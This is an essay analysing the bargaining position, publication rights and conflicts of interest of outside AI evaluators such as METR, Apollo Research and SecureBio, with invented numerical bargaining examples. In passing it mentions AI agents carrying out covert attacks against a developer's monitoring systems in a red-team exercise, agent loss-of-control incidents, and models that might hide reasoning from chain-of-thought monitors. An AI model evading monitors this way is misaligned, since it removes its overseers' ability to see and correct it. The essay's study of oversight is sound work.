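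An evaluator can also lose access to models while it is otherwise healthy. Usually the developer withdraws access, but a government can also force it to do so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, and Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved American organizations.

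It is not known whether any external evaluator lost access. A longer restriction of this kind could exclude the British institute, the only evaluator Anthropic named for Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, but Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that it also has offices in the United States, so it might be able to continue from there. American groups could take over some of the work. If the order applied to everyone outside the developer, no outside group could replace them until the government lifted it.

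Political attack is the hardest to assess, because no government is known to have forced an evaluator to stop. The nearest case is the same action against Anthropic, which is a developer. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that AI researchers and security leaders feared the action would discourage American companies from building tools that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Evaluators are similarly vulnerable, since a developer that wants good relations with the government could stop inviting a group that officials dislike, and might never have to explain why.

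If White House complaints about the existing groups' ties to developers led a developer to stop inviting one of the groups, the developer could turn to government testers, but they are even more exposed to politics. A private group would find it difficult to replace the American centre's expertise in national security. The British institute could cover part of that work if it still had access to American models.

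## How dependence on access weakens evaluators in negotiation

METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio often accept a few days of access to a frontier model and let developers remove evidence from the resulting reports. Being hard to replace would normally let them insist on good terms, since only a handful of groups can test these models properly and rival developers want the same ones. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

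### What each side has if talks fail

Evaluators' scarcity gives them little bargaining power because a developer can release a model without them. More than a year passed between METR's first pilots and its test of GPT-4o, and developers kept releasing models during that time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after METR passed up the chance to test it. According to NPR, no law requires outside tests, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, for use "where appropriate".

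Evaluators have much less to fall back on if a negotiation fails. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that DeepSeek and Qwen had already released. Those three assessments were useful, but METR needed OpenAI's agreement to read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought. METR also names xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, a tie missing from the June 2026 lists.

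An invented example shows how these fallbacks affect the split. Suppose a test is worth 12 units in total to the two sides, where a unit can stand for anything they value, such as days of access, freedom to publish or a better reputation. If they fail to agree, the developer releases the model untested and still gets 8, while the evaluator has little to report and gets 0. An agreement therefore adds 12 − 8 − 0 = 4 units. If each side gets its fallback plus half of that gain, the developer gets 10 and the evaluator gets 2.

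If the law forbids release without a test, the developer's fallback drops to 0, the gain from agreeing rises to 12, and each side gets 6. This triples the evaluator's share, although the evaluator is no better at testing than before.

The mathematician John Nash proposed this way of dividing a gain in 1950. With G for the total, d for the developer's fallback and e for the evaluator's, the evaluator gets:

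(G + e − d) / 2

The table applies the formula to several invented situations, each with a total of 12. When a second evaluator is available, it would run an equally good test for 2 units, so the developer's fallback is 10.

| Invented situation | Developer's fallback | Evaluator's fallback | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing voluntary, one capable evaluator | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Testing voluntary, second evaluator available | 10 | 0 | 1 |
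| Testing required, one capable evaluator | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Testing required, second evaluator available | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Testing voluntary, but an untested release would embarrass the developer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Testing voluntary, evaluator has other worthwhile work | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Testing voluntary, refusal also costs the evaluator 3 units of future work | 8 | −3 | 0.5 |

Being the only capable evaluator is worth 1 extra unit when testing is voluntary and 5 when it is required. Scarcity therefore helps evaluators when developers must have a test or badly want one from a particular group, but does little when developers can release the model without one. Scarcity also helps a little if it keeps an evaluator busy, since a group with other work loses less by turning a developer down, though most of that other work depends on developers too.

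The example assumes an equal split, which nothing guarantees, and a fixed total, which is not realistic. A report that the evaluator controls is more convincing than one the developer has edited, so a developer that wants to convince the public may gain by offering better terms. A legal requirement would also help less than the example suggests if a hurried test on poor terms could satisfy it. Kokotajlo wants the law to require tests and specify how extensive they must be, which would rule that out.

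### Days instead of weeks

The best-documented case of a short testing window is the test of GPT-6 Astra by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the model's public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days, or six calendar days. It published these figures in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

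This is one evaluator's account of one test, and OpenAI may have had reasons that SecureBio did not give. Still, SecureBio went ahead after the window shrank, probably with good reason, because a narrow test for biological weapons risk is better than none. The developer knows an evaluator that cares about the result will find it hard to refuse any test it is offered.

Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse. Even if testing starts as soon as notice arrives, 14 days include at most ten business days, half of what AEF-1 suggests.

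Researchers told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. A four-day test may therefore allow far less than four days of work.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from companies giving access voluntarily. He is probably right about the first two. Benchmarks would still be expensive if evaluators had a legal right to test, because they would have to pay for unpublished software flaws and skilled people.

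Competition between developers also shortens testing windows, because each extra day of testing before a launch gives a rival another day to launch first. This explains why developers want short windows, but evaluators currently accept them, and test less, because they have less bargaining power. Developers allow more time when no launch is waiting. For example, OpenAI has agreed to six weeks with the nonprofit Transluce and four months with Apollo Research for assessments inside the company.

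### Staying on good terms

An evaluator also has to consider whether a company will invite it back. Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". METR has disclosed, in a report that NPR quotes, that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship" with AI companies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

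These remarks describe an incentive, and people do not always act on their incentives. METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack provides firmer evidence. The two nonprofits planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they say that, apart from the redactions, it lost no evidence that mattered to its conclusions. Both defended the findings and spoke well of the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting,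 editing and redacting.

METR and Redwood's admission is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion because it reflects poorly on them. It also shows that pressure can influence evaluators without any threat. The two groups were worried about the practice of inviting evaluators in general, which is a respectable concern, but it still affected what they wrote.

METR's review of the AI research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is evidence on the other side. METR (2026) wrote in May that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any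 other evaluator.

An evaluator can publicly reject a developer's argument and be invited back, but METR may be the group best able to take that risk. It is funded by donations, and a developer that dropped it would have to explain why it no longer worked with the best-known evaluator in the field. A firm that depends on developers' fees risks more by disagreeing in public. Irregular, for example, waited for its customers to comment before it gave its own account of the open internet connection.

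The risk may therefore be more that evaluators soften their wording, or don't publicly object to a redaction they dispute, than that they reach false conclusions. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the softer wording or the missing objection, because they see only the final report.

### The fight over publication

Evaluators have more freedom to publish than they used to. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its 2023 pilots were entirely covered by non-disclosure agreements and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By June 2026 it could publish a detailed post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

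In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside their offices could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

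Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while Anthropic would keep the right to comment on and approve the reports of new firms. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. The two versions differ little. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and the dispute is largely over what counts as confidential.

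#### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic set out three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, Reuters reported. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

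METR is the only group in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic compared the arrangement to permanent government examiners working inside large banks, but METR's position is weaker because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

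SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, including its work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

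Tiered access is a sensible way to build trust, but it puts newcomers at a further disadvantage. A group in the first tier cannot publish an unwelcome finding without permission, so it has fewer chances to show the public that it is independent. Tiering also gives SecureBio worse terms than METR, although few groups can do SecureBio's work. Anthropic had publicly promised to use evaluators with deep access and editorial freedom, and METR's reputation did a lot to make that promise credible. Anthropic could more easily do without SecureBio's review of one chapter.

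#### OpenAI's four agreements

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire gave them narrower access. Transluce, whose pilot begins in early December, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.

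Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorized, though it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

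That rule could matter a great deal because an employee with a serious worry is likely to be the least willing to raise it with management present. METR had asked developers on 14 October to allow private interviews with staff, presumably for this reason. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

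OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. This did not reassure Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees OpenAI had since fired. He called Altman's promise an "overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but Transluce's description of its access supports his main point.

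Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but the company was under some pressure. It said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI executives had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of loss of control.

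#### The terms side by side

The table compares the published terms. It includes METR's separate review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which began before the three tiers existed.

| Engagement | Access | Control over publication | What the developer can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Not stated separately |
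| Anthropic, second tier: no evaluator named | More information than in the first tier | Evaluator publishes without approval | Not stated in detail; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier: METR | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR publishes without approval | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
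| Anthropic, AI research review: METR | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | METR was free to publish its overall conclusions | Any non-public information; METR could disclose the effect on its findings |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Agreed claims and models; authorized staff | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
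| OpenAI: Transluce | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations | Transluce has editorial control, but can publish no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI: METR | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities; other terms not stated | Confidential information |
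| OpenAI: Goodfire | Model internals | Goodfire will publish findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

METR appears in the table three times, under different terms each time. Its reputation and skills were the same throughout, so the differences probably come from the developers and from when they negotiated. This roughly matches the invented example, where the evaluator's share depends heavily on how much the developer needs the deal.

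Transluce faces an unusually strict limit on what it can publish about internal-only models. OpenAI will give it access to at least one unreleased model, but the public will learn only about released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take a dispute there directly. This provides a safeguard inside OpenAI, but the public will not learn what its most advanced systems are doing if they are unreleased.

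The limit on what Apollo can publish from staff conversations is easier to defend. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable because a casual remark can be wrong, and a published error would hurt both organizations. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

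### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's report of 5 November shows how a broad redaction right can affect an otherwise independent report. Part of METR's evidence that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace came from Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index. Scores on that index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks likely to stop further gains.

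The public cannot check that last finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's summary of the redactions appears in German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an unofficial repost on a site with its own commentary. According to that text, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

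METR also said that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers need to see the evidence itself, not just a summary, when experts could reasonably disagree about it. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

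Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they were extensive and made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

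The second reason is serious, because it would be perverse for a company to publish a way to speed up AI research if outsiders think the pace is already dangerous. But withholding the method protects Anthropic's lead as well as it protects the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered. Reuters found the same difficulty in the negotiations over embedded evaluators, where the information a developer guards most closely can be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

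There is some evidence that Anthropic did not simply remove what embarrassed it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, yet METR's report, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, states that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company intent on protecting its image would have fought hard to remove that sentence, but the agreement left METR free to publish its overall conclusions, so Anthropic may have had no right to remove it.

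Another evaluator could check such evidence under the same confidentiality rules as METR and publish only whether it agreed. That would protect Anthropic's methods and still give the public a second opinion. But it would require a second group with the right skills and access, and only METR has that level of access at Anthropic.

The third-tier terms may lead to a different result next time. McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded programme. Under the new terms, Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, and facts about what speeds up research do not obviously fall into any category it has named. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives those categories as examples, so the list may be longer. METR's first report from inside the programme should show how narrow the categories are.

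### What AEF-1 requires and who uses it

An evaluator that adopts AEF-1, Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations, answers questions about the conditions of its work and its conflicts of interest. SecureBio has used it, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. NPR reports that several evaluation organizations, which it does not name, have adopted it voluntarily. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.

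So far, AEF-1 seems to serve mainly as a way to disclose testing conditions, despite the word "minimum" in its title. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra in a fifth of the recommended time and reported the shortfall. No evaluator appears to have publicly refused a test because the terms fell below the standard. METR did decline to test GPT-5.5, but for other reasons, according to OpenAI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman mocks the standard, finds gaps in its conflict-of-interest rules, and argues that it cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing present evaluations. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of not being invited back. This objection is hard to answer because a standard can regulate existing contracts, but the pressure comes from contracts that an evaluator hopes to get.

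The Forum's open letter of 18 September tries to go further. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, and developers to help them disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work. Reuters reports that the letter also asks for protection from retaliation and has more than 200 signatures, including that of neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A ban on retaliation would help against open threats or sudden loss of access, but it would do little to stop a developer from quietly inviting a different evaluator the next year, since there are always other plausible reasons for the choice.

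#### Whether evaluators could refuse together

If every capable evaluator rejected offers below a common standard, a developer could no longer play one off against another. In the invented example with voluntary testing, a developer that releases an untested model gets 8 of the 12 units, so evaluators acting together could demand almost 4 units but no more. That is about twice what one gets alone. If they held out for 5, the developer would be left with 7 and would do better to skip the test.

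Joint refusal by evaluators would be far more powerful if the law required a test. A developer with no alternative would have to accept almost any terms, and a closed group of evaluators could then overcharge or delay releases for poor reasons. The law might therefore need to protect developers too, for example with a public list of accredited evaluators that newcomers can join.

Even the modest gain under voluntary testing would be hard to get. An evaluator that abandons the standard and accepts 2 units does better than one that holds out and gets nothing. Developers can also hire consultancies that never signed up to the standard. Many evaluators entered this work because they worry about dangerous models, so a boycott that left the next model untested would work against their own goals.

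One evaluator can start disclosing its access terms without waiting for the others. When SecureBio publishes the number of days it received, journalists can report it, and a short window becomes slightly more embarrassing for the developer. In the example, this lowers the developer's fallback, and the evaluator gains half a unit for each unit the fallback drops. The effect depends on people noticing and caring, which is far from certain.

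Some new agreements let evaluators disclose more about their access negotiations. Transluce will report what further access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same in a common format, readers could compare developers and see which ones habitually refuse requests. Evaluators would still have to be willing to publish comparisons that reflect badly on a company whose next model they hope to test.

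## What follows when one evaluator serves rival developers

METR examined the most capable internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in early 2026, although the four companies do not show one another their unreleased models. In September Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with them, suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models directly. Curi reported that some people thought this unlikely because the competition is so fierce. A shared evaluator can compare rivals without any of them seeing another's systems, but each developer has to trust it with secrets that its other clients would like to know.

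### What an evaluator learns from several clients

An evaluator that has attacked one company's safeguards is probably better at attacking the next company's. In March, for example, METR ran an exercise against Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR (2026) reports that the exercise produced records of AI agents carrying out covert attacks and a small test set on devising attack strategies, both of which METR expected to help Anthropic improve its monitoring. METR has since run a similar exercise at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it and METR have preliminarily agreed on another.

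An evaluator that works with rival developers can apply the skills it gains at one to another more easily than it can share its findings. If METR suspected that OpenAI's monitors had the same flaw as Anthropic's, it could test for the flaw but could hardly tell OpenAI why it had thought to look for it.

An evaluator that works for several developers can also see whether a weakness is specific to one company or common across the industry. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four developers supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September that covered the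 Hugging Face attack and industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents. A single developer could have described only its own agents, and would have had some reason to call their behaviour typical.

Unequal access can make such comparisons misleading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR has deeper access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which conceded in a footnote to its announcement that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Suppose two developers each have ten serious problems, and METR can see enough to find eight at one and three at the other. The more open developer would look much worse. METR can reduce this effect by stating how much it could examine, but a headline comparing eight problems with three would probably leave that out.

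### How secrets could pass between clients

An evaluator with n clients creates n(n − 1) routes by which one client's secret could reach another, so there are 12 routes with four clients. If each of the four had a separate evaluator, there would be no such routes, although each evaluator would still have to keep its client's secrets from everyone else.

Information can leak between rival developers without anyone intending it. A researcher who has learned at one company that a training method works might ask sharper questions about it at the next, and the questions alone could be a hint that it works.

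METR already holds information that a rival would value. For the November report on Anthropic's pace of development, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. A competitor that knew those scores could work out how far ahead or behind it was and change its plans. Investors would want them too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or taking its funding. A rule limited to the developer's own shares would not cover shares in Google or Meta, whose prices the same scores might affect.

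Anthropic also withholds its model architecture from METR, even from the six METR researchers inside the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But Anthropic says evaluators need to know how a developer trained its models and how the safeguards work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). This division seems workable for many questions, because METR can study what a model does without knowing exactly how Anthropic built it.

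Testing a model without seeing its architecture works less well when the architecture affects the risk. Evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, and a developer could in principle build a network that does more of its reasoning internally and less in words. An evaluator that could not see the architecture would have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

METR's other clients may be a reason for the restriction, but this is only an inference. Anthropic calls information about computing power and training commercially sensitive, and it might withhold its architecture even from an evaluator with no other clients.

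#### Separation inside the evaluator

METR limits what its staff know about each client. After the March exercise, it gave Anthropic a 26-page report and shared a redacted version with only some METR staff. This fits its policy that only the researchers directly involved know a developer's identity at the start of an engagement. It is unclear how strictly METR separates the six researchers at Anthropic from the colleagues who will work at OpenAI.

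Strict separation would make mistakes harder to catch, because colleagues could not read each other's reports and outsiders often see even less of the evidence. It would also make developers harder to compare, because somebody has to know about several companies to compare them. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR prepared a private report for each participant, let participants approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote one public report. Each developer could learn about its rivals only what those rivals had agreed to publish, while some people at METR presumably saw everything.

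Separate teams would also use up staff quickly. METR listed 32 technical and operations staff by name. If each of the four developers in the Frontier Risk Report had its own team of six, and nobody served on two teams, METR would need 24 people, three quarters of those listed. The teams would take up an even larger share of the technical staff, since some of the 32 do not do technical work.

No leak from an evaluator to a rival developer is publicly known. The two attacks on METR's systems in 2026 apparently exposed nothing sensitive. Developers may still be right to fear leaks, because a rival that received a useful hint would have no reason to announce it.

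### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most prominent accusation so far is that a developer's staff passed information to an outside group. On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three people because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, an AFP report, adds that the alleged violations included work involving an external organization that evaluates AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing The Wall Street Journal, identifies the three as Tomek Korbak of the safety team and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. It notes that the reports did not identify the information or the group that received it.

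Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, named METR in posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

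Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organizations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. His work concerned commitments across several companies to keep models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

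OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company forgives mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

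OpenAI has made no evidence public, and the researchers have an interest in their own version, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The two sides agree that OpenAI objected to how its staff shared information with outsiders. They disagree about whether the three researchers broke a clear rule and whether that was the real reason for firing them.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make evaluations worse, because an evaluator inside a company gets much of its information from employees who are willing to talk. Wang wrote that colleagues who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Anthropic's short list of subjects that its staff may not discuss with METR protects employees as well as secrets, because they know in advance what they may not say. Permission to speak to an evaluator offers less protection unless it also makes clear what an employee may discuss,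 and by Korbak's account, the permission he had did not help him.

METR's work for Anthropic may have made OpenAI more sensitive about what its staff told METR. This would be a natural worry, but neither side has mentioned it.

### Conflict rules and cool-off periods

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for evaluators who work inside the company. A conflict disclosure states ties that might bias an evaluator, such as shares, a relative's job or a recent employer. A cool-off period temporarily bars someone who has left one organization from taking a certain job or assignment elsewhere. Depending on the rule, it could keep a developer's former employee from assessing that developer, or keep an evaluator from joining a developer soon after inspecting its competitors.

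Under the terms that Transluce published, OpenAI can also screen the people an evaluator sends for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company such control. The objection has some merit, because a developer could exclude a critic by claiming a conflict of interest. But some screening is necessary, since OpenAI might otherwise have to admit a researcher who was about to start a job at Anthropic.

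Bak-Coleman thinks that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is too lax on conflicts of interest. He argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard is weak on ties through family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his satirical example, an evaluator leaves an AI company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister, and sets up a testing organization with money from their father's charity. Their father had also been asked to invest in the company. The example shows how someone could stay close to a company after giving up his job and shares.

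One of his objections is that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. A developer that controlled an evaluator could inspect rivals that use the same evaluator.

Stricter rules would reduce the number of people available. Suppose 100 people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and 20 of them move between developers and evaluators each year. If everyone who moves has to wait before doing any evaluation work, the number waiting at any time is:

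W = mT

If 20 of the 100 people move each year, a six-month wait would sideline 10 of them at any given time, and a two-year wait would sideline 40. If the developers paid them during the wait, they would be supporting future evaluators. If the evaluators paid, small groups would suffer most.

A narrower rule could bar people only from evaluating their former employer. A shared evaluator could easily follow this rule, since a former Anthropic employee could work on Google's or OpenAI's models in the meantime. But someone who knows Anthropic's secrets might then be working with OpenAI, so the rule would reduce the risk of bias while increasing the risk of a leak. An evaluator with only one client would not face this trade-off, but it would have no other developer's models to assign to the conflicted employee.

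### The dispute over METR's ties

METR refuses developers' money but has accepted free use of their models since its early days. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a METR statement that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic provided compute credits to support its research. Similarly, Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute.

Free access is probably becoming more valuable as evaluators hand more of their work to AI. The report on the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that the researchers "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" and described the agents as much less reliable than human researchers. If METR paid for all its model use, it would depend less on developers' goodwill, but it would send its donors' money to the companies it tests. Several rival developers give METR access, so losing one would not stop the rest of its work,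 and in this respect it is safer than an evaluator that depends on a single company.

The personal ties are harder to judge. METR replied that Paul Christiano, who is married to one of the lead Hugging Face investigators, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that he was a director during the investigation, but it does not show when OpenAI first approached him, and such appointments usually take some time to arrange. There is no evidence that the appointment influenced the report, which described OpenAI's failures at length.

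The investigation also had weaknesses unrelated to the investigators' marriages. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident. These problems could have affected the findings.

Critics also point to staff who move between developers and evaluators, such as the Anthropic employee who recently joined METR. Some of METR's people have drawn criticism for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has long worried about AI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a reasonable defence of their competence, but it does not address the concern about bias. An evaluator that favoured its staff's former employer could also harm that company's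 competitors, because readers compare the reports.

Some of the criticism comes from White House officials who favour letting the industry police itself, which gives them their own reasons to doubt the existing groups. Experts in CNA's report raised a separate complaint, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Stricter rules about marriages and former jobs would not solve that problem. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluator, and would still have to choose from much the same small group.

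### Whether a severe report could cost other work

An evaluator that writes a severe report could lose the client it criticized. The report could also frighten that client's rivals, who might expect the same treatment. But an evaluator known for leniency might lose clients that want the public to believe its reports.

An invented example shows how these pressures change with the number of clients. An evaluator has n clients, each worth one unit of work, and has found something serious at one of them. If it reports the problem plainly, it loses that client with probability q and each of the others with probability s. If it plays the problem down, it keeps that client but loses each of the others with probability r, because they may discover what it did. The expected losses are:

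plain report: q + s(n − 1)

softened report: r(n − 1)

The plain report costs less when r − s > q/(n − 1). In the table, q is always 0.3. When rivals mainly punish leniency, r is 0.2 and s is 0.05, and when they mainly punish severity, r is 0.05 and s is 0.2.

| Clients | Rivals punish leniency: plain report | Rivals punish leniency: softened report | Rivals punish severity: plain report | Rivals punish severity: softened report |
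|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
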